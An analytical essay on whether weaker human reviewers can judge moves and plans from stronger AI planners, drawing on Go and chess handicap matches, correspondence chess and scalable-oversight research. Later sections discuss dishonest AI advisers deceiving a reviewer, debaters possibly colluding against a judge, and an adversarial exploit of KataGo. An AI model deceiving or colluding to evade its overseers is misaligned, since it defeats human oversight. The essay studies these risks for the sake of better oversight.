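If the measure has a maximum, both performances rise toward it and the gap between them eventually vanishes. Without a maximum, the gap usually persists or grows. It disappears only if performance rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where a cheap phone can now beat a world champion as reliably as a supercomputer can. The phone has caught up on that measure, but the supercomputer would still beat it in a match between the two.

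The result doesn't apply directly to people because it requires the follower to keep improving, and the best chess players seem to have stopped, or nearly so. If people level off below the maximum of a bounded measure, the gap grows until the engine reaches that maximum, then stays constant instead of closing.

Many tasks outside games have no such ceiling, or none that anyone expects to reach soon. The best result in a chess game is a win, but nobody knows the best possible design for a battery, and a team that masters one project can take on a larger one. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same AI system. One checks the system's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so the success rate can't exceed 100%. The other wants to give the system the longest task it can finish with tolerable reliability, and the length of that task has no obvious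 limit.

The two measures are closely related. If a task consists of n independent steps, each of which fails with probability ε, the longest task that succeeds with probability q has

n = log(q) / log(1 − ε).

If the earlier numbers are the percentages of steps that go wrong, and q is one half, people can complete about 7 steps at a 10% error rate and about 8 at 8%. The engine can complete about 34 steps at 2% and 69 at 1%. So as both improve, the gap in error rates shrinks from 8 percentage points to 7, but the gap in task length more than doubles. The formula leaves out the fact that people, and engines that check their work, repair some of their mistakes and can therefore complete longer tasks.

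Errors can become less frequent and still do more harm in total if each one does more damage. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of an AI system that misbehaves less often but can cause more harm each time, so the expected harm rises.

### What each measure says about a reviewer

Someone choosing between two reviewers can use a fixed grader to measure loss per move, or its equivalent in another field. This measure shows which reviewer makes better decisions and whether training has helped. If Guid and Bratko are right, even a modest grader will usually rank clearly different reviewers correctly. However, loss per move doesn't show whether either reviewer is keeping up with the planner.

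The difference in loss is the average extra loss from carrying out the reviewer's choice instead of the planner's. In the example, it falls from 8 to 7 per decision, so overruling the planner does slightly less harm than before.

The ratio matters more for deciding how much weight to give an objection. Suppose the reviewer is wrong about 10% of decisions and the planner about 2%, independently. When exactly one of them is right, it is the reviewer in about 16% of cases. After both improve, to 8% and 1%, that share falls to about 10%, so each of the reviewer's objections is less likely to be correct even though the reviewer has become more competent.

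For a task with a fixed standard, the reviewer's error rate may be all that matters. A person who can reliably verify that a bridge design meets a load limit can still do so after the planner improves, as long as the designs don't become harder to check. When plans keep getting longer, task length is the better guide. A reviewer who misjudges 8% of steps would judge all 69 steps of a plan correctly only about three times in a thousand.

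## What handicap matches show about the size of the gap

In a handicap match, a person plays the engine directly, so it requires neither a shared rating list nor a third program to grade the moves. Few people have played such matches under serious conditions. In the most important one, in July 2026, the world's best Go player received a two-stone handicap against KataGo and won two of three games.

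### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Shin played Black in Seoul on July 17, 19 and 21, and each game began with two black stones on the board. In an even game White receives about seven points, called komi, to make up for Black's first move. KataGo received only half a point. KataGo estimated that Shin began 18.5 points ahead with a 99% chance of winning.

Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, and the organizers stopped it from calculating while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo may have run on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a machine-written news brief.

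Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a Go school's course on the match, says these conditions were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance. Most observers expected Shin to lose. According to 观察者网, the news agency Yonhap reported that people in the Go world would have counted a single win by Shin as a success. 观察者网 also cites the newspaper Chosun Ilbo as saying that KataGo had crushed professionals in earlier two-stone games.

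Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026). KataGo had opened with a strange approach to one of his corners. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Frank Lantz, who writes the blog Donkeyspace, that Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo was set up to trick a weaker opponent, and became too cautious. Under pressure, Shin then overcorrected, started a fight in the center and lost it.

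In the second game Shin changed his approach and chose the "flying knife", one of the longest standard corner sequences in Go, which fills a large part of the board with moves he knew by heart. Each move he played from memory left KataGo one fewer chance to outplay him. Morse thinks KataGo followed the sequence because its search treated the corner as a difficult fight and could not account for an opponent who had memorized the answers, many of them from KataGo itself. KataGo attacked in the middlegame, and Shin said afterward that he had thought for a while he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that he was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

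Before the last game, Shin said he would avoid fighting and take secure territory. He mostly did so, apart from an attack at move 80 that gave him a large area from the top of the board to the center. He then counted the score repeatedly, played safely to the end and won by 11.5 points.

### The points he gave back

Shin's 18.5-point lead disappeared in the first game. He won the second by 4.5 points, so the lead shrank by 14, and in the third it shrank by only 7. Players don't count the score after a resignation, so the first game gives only a lower limit on the points he lost. If he lost at least 18.5 in that game, he lost an average of at least 13 points a game over the match.

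These are net figures, since

final margin = 18.5 − points Shin lost + points KataGo lost.

The 7-point margin doesn't measure how far Shin's play was from perfect, because KataGo may have lost points too. Shin could have lost 7 points and KataGo none, or Shin 12 and KataGo 5. KataGo was behind throughout the third game, and an engine that is behind may try moves that lose points if the opponent replies correctly.

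It also mixes mistakes with points given up deliberately. A player who is 15 points ahead may have a choice between the best move, which leaves a complicated fight, and a move worth two points less that settles the area. Giving up the two points is sensible if the player could lose twenty in the fight. Morse thinks Shin did this on purpose for much of the third game, giving up some of his lead to make the remaining moves easier.

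Other losses were unintentional, and most were tiny. Morse believes that Shin calculated sequences at least as well as KataGo did. Shin had more trouble judging which of two sequences led to the better position when the positions were quite different and both were winning by seven or eight points. A slightly wrong choice may lose a fifth of a point. The full 7 points average about 0.06 points a move over Shin's roughly 110 moves. An engine could grade each move separately, but a move that loses two points would get the same grade whether Shin misjudged the position or deliberately gave up the points to simplify it.

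All this makes it hard to infer how Shin would do in an even game. His errors account for less than the 7 points he lost, because he chose to give some of them away. But without a head start he would have no points to give up to keep the game simple, and he would have to enter the kind of fight that lost him the first game. Morse told Lantz he didn't believe the literal reading of a 7-point loss, which is that Shin would be competitive if he merely had Black with no komi. Shin doesn't believe it either, and Live in the Future's blog post *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes him as saying that nobody can currently beat AI on even terms.

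The same post argues that the gap depends on playing style, since Shin lost more points when he fought than when he played quietly. That seems likely, and other professionals also try to avoid fights against engines. But three games are too few to separate the effect of style from luck or from Shin getting used to his opponent, and the post suggests that a proper test would take about thirty.

KataGo's settings may also have made it weaker than it could have been. It has a mode for handicap games, which its developers trained by having two copies play each other with unequal amounts of search. The copy with more search learned to set problems that its opponent would probably fail to solve. In ordinary mode, KataGo plays as if its opponent were as strong as itself, which is a poor strategy for winning back 18 points from a human. Morse says the organizers turned down some of the handicap features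 for this match. Shin noticed the effect, remarking that KataGo would not gamble even when it was behind. Spectators who ran KataGo at home with longer searches also found different moves during the fight in the second game, some of which might have been harder to answer.

### Two stones or more for other professionals

The Chinese engine FineArt regularly plays casual games against professionals on the Fox Go server, giving them a two-stone handicap, with a minute per move for each side. Morse puts its winning rate at about 90%, slightly lower against the very best players and higher against average professionals. When a human wins, the margin is usually between half a point and 3.5 points, so Shin's 11.5-point win was unusually large.

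An engine's estimate of winning chances may mean little in a game against a person. KataGo gave Shin a 99% chance at the start, but professionals win about one game in ten against FineArt from the same starting position. The 99% estimate would be reasonable if two equally strong engines played on from there.

If Shin had only a 10% chance of winning each game against KataGo, he would have won at least two of three about 3% of the time. So his chances under the match conditions were probably better than an ordinary professional's on the Fox server. How much better is unclear, because two wins in three games are compatible with a true winning rate from about 10% to 99%.

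In *Code Name*, the forum user xela (2026) pieced together the results of another event, BlueSpot, held on April 14, 2026. Its organizers offered professionals cash to beat an engine and changed the handicap after each game.

| Games | Stones | Human's thinking time | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineArt on the Fox server | 2 | One minute a move | About 10% |
| Shin against KataGo | 2 | Five hours, then 30 seconds a move | 2 of 3 |
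| BlueSpot | 3 | Five minutes, then three periods of 30 seconds | 0 of 1 |
| BlueSpot | 4 | Same | 1 of 1 |
| BlueSpot | 5 | Same | 1 of 3 |
| BlueSpot | 6 | Same | 2 of 2 |

The humans in the BlueSpot games did better with four stones than with five, although the extra stone should have helped them. The three-stone game ended when the human ran out of time. Seven fast games by players whom xela could not name are too little evidence to establish the right handicap, though they suggest that three stones may not be enough for every professional at fast time controls. Xela had expected a fair handicap to be three or four stones, based on games that the Japanese professional Nakane played against KataGo in 2024.

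Before AlphaGo, some professionals believed that they could beat a perfect player with three stones. Another user in the thread recalls a saying, which he thinks came from the great twentieth-century player Go Seigen, that two stones against God would be uncertain, three would be nearly safe, and with four he would bet his life. Professionals now seem to need two or three stones against KataGo, which is not perfect. Morse estimates that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, because the strongest engines can barely beat one another. This evidence is weak because engines trained in similar ways can share the same mistakes, and KataGo fails some endgame problems that have exact solutions. If Morse is right, though, a typical professional might need three or four stones against a perfect player, close to the earlier guesses.

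### Chess with a missing rook or knight

Chess has many more handicap games because volunteers adapted the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero to play without some of its pieces. By December 2025 these "odds bots" had played more than a million games online. Most were fast and casual, but on November 29, 2025, players at a chess club in Jerusalem faced the bots under long time limits, with prize money for wins and draws.

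The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved at the speed of a blitz game, in which each side has only a few minutes, and one home computer ran up to twelve of its games at once. In 31 of the 38 games, Leela started without a rook. It won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points out of 31. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the average rating of its opponents as 2166. A score of 71% corresponds to a lead of about 155 rating points, so without a rook Leela performed like a person rated about 2321.

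This number has an advantage over engine rating lists because it is on the human scale, but it also has problems. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings. Against titled players alone, Leela performed at 2417. One reason for the difference is that its settings are based on an opponent strong enough to score 50% from the starting position, so when it is far behind it will accept an early draw by repetition. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

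From these results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow chess, an international master rated about 2400 would break even with Leela at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds. The Jerusalem games contributed little to the second estimate, since Leela played only two of them at knight odds. It won both, including one against the highest-rated player in the event, who was rated 2463.

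The organizers also used Stockfish to measure the accuracy of the humans' moves, and nobody had won with less than 97%. They conclude that winning with an extra rook requires near-perfect play. That conclusion is too strong, because the Lichess accuracy formula penalizes the same mistake less when a player is far ahead, so 97% is easier to reach with an extra rook than in an even game.

Thinking time changes the result enormously. The table gives Leela's scores, counting draws as half a point.

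| Opponents | Missing piece | Human's thinking time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 22 of 31 |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5 of 59 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 of 14 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz | 14 of 16 |

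Leela's performance rating at rook odds was 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow chess, almost 600 points lower. The human opponents were different, but performance ratings account for their strength. More time probably helps humans in Go too, and this may be the main reason Shin, with five hours, did so much better than professionals who get a minute a move against FineArt.

Nakamura is among the three highest-rated players in the world and a specialist in fast chess. He drew a match in bullet chess, which is faster still, against a version of Leela playing without its queen. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura was surprised to lose at rook odds, especially by such a score, since he had White in eight of the fourteen games. His score at rook odds corresponds to a deficit of about 130 rating points, compared with about 340 at knight odds. Part of the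 difference could be chance, and Leela had a faster graphics card for the later match. Even so, the extra advantage of rook odds over knight odds seems much smaller than the usual piece values of five and three suggest. Leela's operators argue that those values apply to endgames, and that at the start of the game rook odds are worth about 4 and knight odds about 3.

### Engines trained to play from behind

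Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds bots, expects them to improve much faster than engines can in ordinary chess.

An ordinary engine is badly suited to starting without a piece. It evaluates each move as if the opponent will find the best reply, so when it is missing a rook, it evaluates nearly every move as losing. These evaluations are little help in finding the positions that a person is likely to misplay. The engine may also exchange pieces when it should keep them. Kaufman gives the example that being outnumbered nine to eight is better than being outnumbered five to four, so the side that is behind should avoid equal exchanges.

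The odds bots' networks start from Leela's standard ones and are then trained separately for odds games. Their operators also choose the openings and adjust the search. Kaufman reports that the bots score far better at odds than any ordinary engine, at least against programs trained to play like humans. Some forum users think the bots simply pick the trickiest move. Kaufman partly disagrees, since avoiding exchanges helps against any opponent. On either view, a bot can get better at odds games without getting better at ordinary chess.

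In 2020, David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 at knight odds, which puts Komodo about 280 rating points below him. If Smerdon was rated around 2500, Komodo was performing at a little over 2200 without its knight. Leela's estimated rating at the same odds is now 2600, almost 400 points higher. Ordinary engines have gained perhaps 100 points over those years in matches against one another. Six games against one grandmaster make the 400-point figure very imprecise, but most of the gain probably comes from training for odds rather than from a widening gap in chess strength.

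Humans can learn to play odds games too. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish with a winning score over 30 blitz games against a bot that gives up its queen in return for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower time limit, and only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 points to 14, after losing on his first day. Xiong said that playing many earlier games against the version without a queen had helped, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Like Shin in his second game, he had learned how to handle this particular opponent.

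### Beating KataGo without a head start

An opponent's habits can matter even more than this. Around 2022, Tony Wang and other researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it exposed a serious weakness: KataGo misjudged positions in which one group of stones lay inside another. The program let KataGo form a ring around some of the program's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

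The method was simple enough for people to learn. In early 2023 the American Kellin Pelrine studied it and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, without a handicap or a computer's help during play. Pelrine was a strong amateur whom any leading professional would have beaten easily, but a handicap calculated from his results would have given the extra stones to KataGo.

Measuring strength by Elo rating or handicap stones assumes that it is a single quantity, so if Shin is stronger than Pelrine, he should also do better against KataGo. The ring attack is an exception, because Pelrine's wins came from one type of position that KataGo evaluated badly. KataGo was still far stronger than he was in all other positions.

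KataGo's developers responded by training it on the positions it had misjudged. Morse told Lantz that the obvious versions of the attack no longer work and that Shin did not use it. Morse expects KataGo to have many other weaknesses, most of them harder for a person to understand, and thinks more training would remove each one soon after it was found. That may be optimistic, because when researchers tested several such repairs in 2024, some stopped the known attacks but newly trained attackers beat every repair. A match between a human and KataGo is therefore a fair test of skill only if the human chooses to play ordinary Go.

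### Whether the handicap is changing

With hours to think, the best Go player seems to need about two stones against the version of KataGo he played. Most professionals need more than two when they play fast. In slow chess, the break-even rating at knight odds is 2600, which implies that Magnus Carlsen, at 2804, would score about 76% with an extra knight. His fair handicap would therefore be less than a knight, though nobody has tested this in a serious match. In blitz, even an extra rook was not enough for Nakamura. So the gap varies with thinking time by more than the value of a piece.

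It is much harder to say whether the gap has grown or shrunk, because the earlier matches are poor baselines. Yonhap saw the result in Seoul as proof that people can still compete with the best engines and keep improving, but that result can't show improvement without a reliable earlier one to compare it with.

Ke Jie lost all three of his even games to AlphaGo in 2017. The sweep shows that AlphaGo was stronger but not by how much, since it would be equally likely whether Ke needed a handicap of two stones or four to have an even chance. The scores don't show the size of the gap either. Ke lost one game by only half a point, but AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it often gave up points once it was ahead. KataGo does take the score into account, which makes its margins somewhat more informative.

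In January 2019 HanDol, a program from the Korean company NHN, beat five of South Korea's best professionals. The fifth was Shin, then 18. Aju News quotes him as saying that there had been "a big difference in judgment" and that his generation would struggle to win even if they worked hard. Seven years later Morse also attributed KataGo's superiority to better judgment, so the nature of the gap may have changed less than its size, whether the gap grew or shrank.

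The closest thing to a baseline is Lee Sedol's match against HanDol later in 2019, his last before retiring (Asia Business Daily, *Lee Sedol*). According to The Korea Times (2021), Lee had two stones in the first and third games and none in the second. He won only the first. With two stones, then, Lee won one of two games in 2019, and Shin won two of three in 2026. This would be faint evidence of human improvement if HanDol had been as strong as today's KataGo. HanDol was almost certainly weaker, which would make Shin's result more impressive, but Lee was 36 and about to retire, while Shin was at his peak. Five games are too few to show a trend in either direction.

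The sponsors plan to repeat the match every year with the top-ranked player of the time. Morse has heard that they will make KataGo stronger each time, perhaps by turning on its handicap mode and letting it calculate during the opponent's turns. This should keep the matches exciting, but it would make the series unreliable as a measure of the gap, because a loss in 2027 could mean that Shin had declined, KataGo had improved or the organizers had changed its settings.

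A better test is possible because KataGo is open source and its old versions still exist. Professionals could play the version from 2020 every year, with the same handicap, hardware and settings, and their results would show whether people were improving. They could also play the newest version under the same conditions to show whether they were keeping up with it. Both series would need dozens of games a year, and the players would have to agree not to use tricks like the ring attack.

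## Whether people can judge moves and plans they could not have found

Ratings, loss per move and handicaps all measure how well people choose moves. A reviewer instead judges a plan that the planner has already chosen. If judging a plan takes much less skill than finding it, a reviewer can fall far behind the planner in skill and still be useful. If it takes almost as much, the widening gap in chess is a bad sign for reviewers elsewhere.

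### Moves that are hard to find and easy to check

In one well-known chess trick, the smothered mate, Black's king sits in the corner behind its own pawns. White puts the queen next to the king, on a square that a white knight guards, so the king can't take it. A black rook must take the queen instead, which blocks the king's last way out, and the knight then gives checkmate. Players who have never seen the idea rarely consider it, since it begins by giving away the queen. Once somebody shows it to them, they can check it in a minute, because Black has only one legal reply.

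Checking a forced mate can take far less work than finding one. If each side has about b legal moves per turn, a search for a forced mate in n moves covers roughly b^(2n−1) lines, because White moves n times and Black n − 1 times. Someone who already knows White's first move and its answer to every reply has to check only Black's options, or about b^(n−1) lines. With 30 legal moves per turn and a mate in three, that is about 24 million lines to search and 900 to check. If Black has a single legal reply each time, there is only one line to check. Good players and engines skip most of the 24 million lines, but choosing which to skip takes skill that the checker doesn't need.

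### Checking mathematics before understanding it

The same asymmetry appeared in mathematics in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so no two inputs can give the same output. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the model Claude Fable to find a counterexample and announced it in a casual social media post, which Monash Lens described in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. His map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

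(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Checking the counterexample means confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. He thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. The determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients all had to be zero.

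Mathematicians checked that the conjecture was false before they could explain why, and the explanation is still incomplete. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen note that the AI gave no reasons for its answer. They could explain which terms appear in the formulas but not their coefficients. Tao went further and rebuilt the map by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it splits into such a pair in three ways, which is why three inputs can share one output. He still had no fully satisfying geometric reason for one step.

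Most proofs are far longer than this calculation, but a program called a proof assistant can check them if somebody writes them in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map in one proof assistant, Isabelle, and versions for another, Lean, also appeared. The reviewer of a machine-checked proof doesn't have to follow the argument, but does have to trust the program and read the theorem's statement carefully, because the program would also accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement.

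*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three properties of a good verifier: its approvals track the truth, using it takes far less work than producing a candidate, and a system trained to fool it can't do so systematically. The paper says such verifiers exist only where formal rules determine the answer, as in proof checking, running programs and the rules of games. The Jacobian conjecture can be stated in one sentence, but nobody can write "this reorganization will make the hospital run better" in a form that a proof assistant could check. Chess fits only partly, since its rules determine whether a position is checkmate but not whether a quiet move was a good idea.

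### Moves with no short proof

A quiet move threatens nothing, but it may put a knight on a better square and slightly improve White's chances thirty moves later, if White follows up well. To check it, the reviewer has to find White's best answer to each of Black's replies, move after move. This is only a little easier than finding the quiet move, because the planner has supplied one move and left the reviewer to find the rest. A reviewer who analyzes the follow-up badly will conclude that a good move was bad.

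The planner can help a reviewer by showing the continuation it predicts, as engines do. Seeing such continuations helped grandmasters learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but each one covers only one set of replies. A reviewer who asks about a different reply needs another continuation, and after enough questions is mostly trusting the planner's analysis.

Studies of language models offer larger samples than studies of chess for testing whether checking remains easier than solving as problems get harder. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step. The models judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. However, a model that approved every step would have equal shares, since it would misjudge only the incorrect steps. The result therefore shows only that the models rejected more incorrect steps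 than correct ones.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) compares how well GPT-4o and a much smaller, weaker model check answers written by language models. When stronger models wrote the answers, both checkers rejected fewer of the wrong ones, and GPT-4o's advantage shrank. The mistakes that strong problem-solvers still make tend to look right. If human reviewers are similar, training them would help least with catching the best planners' errors.

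### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, people review moves suggested by engines much stronger than they are. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players consult engines as much as they like, but each player must decide every move personally. Players have about five days per move on average, which gives them plenty of time to question the engine's suggestions.

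Almost all correspondence chess games now end in draws. The figures for the first 32 world championship finals come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, and those for later finals come from ICCF reports.

| World championship final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54.4% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74.3% |
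| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 92.6% |
| 34th | Since December 2024 | 100% of games finished by August 2026 |

The change is even larger than these numbers suggest. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2025) reports that 126 games in the 33rd final were drawn, and that the only ten wins occurred because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. Ten players shared the title. According to Tani's next report (2026), the 34th final was 54% complete and every finished game was a draw, though wins tend to take longer and some may still come. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, estimates that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in draws.

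The case that people still contribute rests largely on Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd final. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, describes a bishop move he prepared for a game in 2017. Engines rejected it, even after days of analysis, because it seemed to lose a knight. When Edwards gave them the position four moves further on, after a bishop sacrifice, they evaluated it as winning for White. Edwards had found the idea, and engines much stronger than him then confirmed it. His opponent saw the danger and avoided the sacrifice, but Edwards won anyway.

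That game came before engines that evaluate positions with neural networks. By the time he wrote *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards thought these engines had changed everything and that slow maneuvering might be the main hope left for people. His example is a game from the 32nd final in which he spent 37 moves getting Black to advance a pawn one square. He believed no engine would have planned this, but the game ended in a draw.

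Edwards's title is weak evidence too. He won two games, drew the other fourteen, and took the title on a tiebreak over three rivals with the same score. By his own account, one of the wins came from a clerical error. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* adds that the other came against an opponent who quit the tournament. That opponent lost 13 of his 16 games, while 97% of games among the rest of the field were draws. Edwards attributes poor results by Russian players mostly to sanctions that cut them off from powerful computers, which suggests that hardware matters at least as much as human guidance.

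On the other side, a participant in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) argues that losses are the human's fault, because people try unusual openings, give the computer too little time or lose interest. Another participant points out that the leader of the rating list lost a game after ignoring Stockfish's recommendation. In a Lichess forum thread, *ELO rating*, one user calls human help "pretty much useless now". Another replies that the qualifying rounds, where weaker players use the same engines, still produce wins. The event he cites ran from 2017 to 2020, mostly before the neural engines. Even a current example would be consistent with the view that people lose games by interfering.

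All-draw finals can't settle the dispute, because if good play leads to a draw, players will draw every game whether or not they add anything to their engines. A better test, suggested in the LessWrong thread, would match experienced players with engines against engines alone, or Edwards's setup against an engine run by a novice. Unbalanced openings would help, as they do in matches between engines. According to the thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), the ICCF has started an event of this kind. Nickel describes another, with a scoring system that rewards a player who ends a draw with more material.

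People could once improve on engines' play. In freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and programs beat both the best people and the best programs playing alone, as Shoresh (2024) recounts in *Modeling the Centaur*. One of the human's jobs was to choose when engines recommended different moves. A program now does this, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

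Shoresh trained a network to choose between the moves of Leela and those of a program that imitates human players. The network recognized when each had the advantage better than a chess expert did. A weaker player's suggestions can therefore still be useful if something can tell which ones to use, though here a network did that rather than a person. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) distinguishes a team that beats the unaided person from one that also beats the machine alone. Correspondence players with engines certainly beat unaided players, but no recent result shows that they also beat engines alone.

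This is only partly reassuring for reviewers. The best correspondence players make the final decision on each move without visibly hurting their results, even though their engines are hundreds of rating points stronger than they are. But they can get a second opinion from an equally strong engine that has no stake in the game. Their results may also hold up simply because they approve nearly everything their engines suggest, in which case their approval adds little protection.

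### Advisers who may be lying

A planner might also want the reviewer to make a mistake. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) points out that a dishonest adviser can say anything an honest one can. The best move may look strange, so an honest adviser may have to recommend moves that are good and also look good.

In 2023 a LessWrong user organized games, beginning with *Deception Chess*, to see how people judge moves they could not have found themselves. A weak player faced a computer opponent with advice from three stronger players, one honest and two trying to make the player lose. In the first game, the player was rated very roughly 800 to 900, the opponent perhaps 1200 to 1300, and the strongest adviser around 1500 to 1600. The player won, whereas a player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to score about 9% without advice.

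The player still thought there was a 70% chance that a dishonest adviser was the honest one. That adviser had planned to give good advice at first and betray the player later, but the computer's position collapsed too soon for this to work. He once falsely warned that the queen could be trapped, to steer the player away from what he thought was the best move. Later analysis showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved the player from a serious mistake. The group also rejected a winning simplification that the honest adviser proposed, because it looked suspicious.

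The player reported that judging the suggested moves was much easier than thinking of them, and that the advice included good moves he would never have considered. He didn't need to know who was lying as long as he could compare the positions the moves led to.

In the second game, a player new to chess, whose advisers were rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com, lost to a computer. At the decisive moment, short of time, he followed one of the two lying advisers and captured a rook, though the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder. He identified both liars afterward. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two with him and fell back on general principles, which liars can use just as easily. His confusion about chess notation also contributed to the loss.

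The organizer managed only two games, and the players differed in strength, experience and confidence with the rules, so the games are illustrations more than data. Still, the contrast between the games suggests that advice may help only when the reviewer can follow a concrete line far enough to see that it works, an idea worth testing.

### Oversight as a function of an Elo gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success at oversight depends on the difference in strength. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, with language models in both roles. Each model has a general rating, taken from a website where people vote on models' answers, and a separate rating for each role. They calculate the overseer's chance of success by applying the usual Elo formula to the two sides' role ratings.

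They then modeled how a game rating E depends on general ability g:

- E = E₁ when g is at most g₁;
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂;
- E = E₂ when g is at least g₂.

The graph of this relationship is flat, then sloped, then flat again. Below g₁, a model is too weak to play sensibly, so getting a little stronger makes no difference. On the slope, each extra point of general ability raises skill at the game by α points. Above g₂, the model has mastered the game, and further ability adds nothing. Engels and colleagues checked this shape with a counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can force a win. A reviewer who knows this can judge the moves of even a much cleverer opponent. On a task with an upper plateau, the reviewer therefore needs general ability of only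 g₂, which may be far below the planner's.

In the debate task, two models argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third judged the transcript. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, judges with more general ability did better, while the debaters' rating stayed flat as their ability rose, presumably because a better liar also faced a better opponent. Two other question sets gave similar results, but on a fourth the judges hardly improved with ability either. If the debaters' rating really is flat, stronger debaters don't make the judge do worse, and the judge's own ability limits how well it does.

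The main estimate by Engels and colleagues is for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 general Elo points, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time. That is less than two percentage points better than a judge who tosses a coin once, though well above the 9% that a chess player would score at the same disadvantage.

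The estimate extrapolates from fitted lines, and no human judges took part. The debaters also followed instructions to oppose each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. The result is better evidence that an unaided weak judge gains little from a debate than that 400 points is a meaningful limit.

In ordinary review, one system usually recommends an answer and one person decides whether to accept it, without a debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared this arrangement with debate. Weak judges did slightly better with a single adviser than with a debate when the adviser argued for the right answer, but much worse when it argued for the wrong one. On a set of closed questions, judges who heard a debate were about as accurate as judges who answered the question themselves.

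A follow-up, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reports that a critic helps a weaker judge grade a stronger model's answers. This is a narrower task than approving plans, since the grades are used to train the model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there was still no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

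### Which plans a weaker reviewer can judge

How well people can judge a plan they could not have found depends largely on the claim they are checking. A smothered mate proves that White wins, whether or not another move would have won sooner. A claim that no better plan exists is usually much harder to check because it covers every alternative. Reviewers can therefore judge a plan better when it only has to be good enough, by a standard defined precisely in advance, such as the load a bridge must carry.

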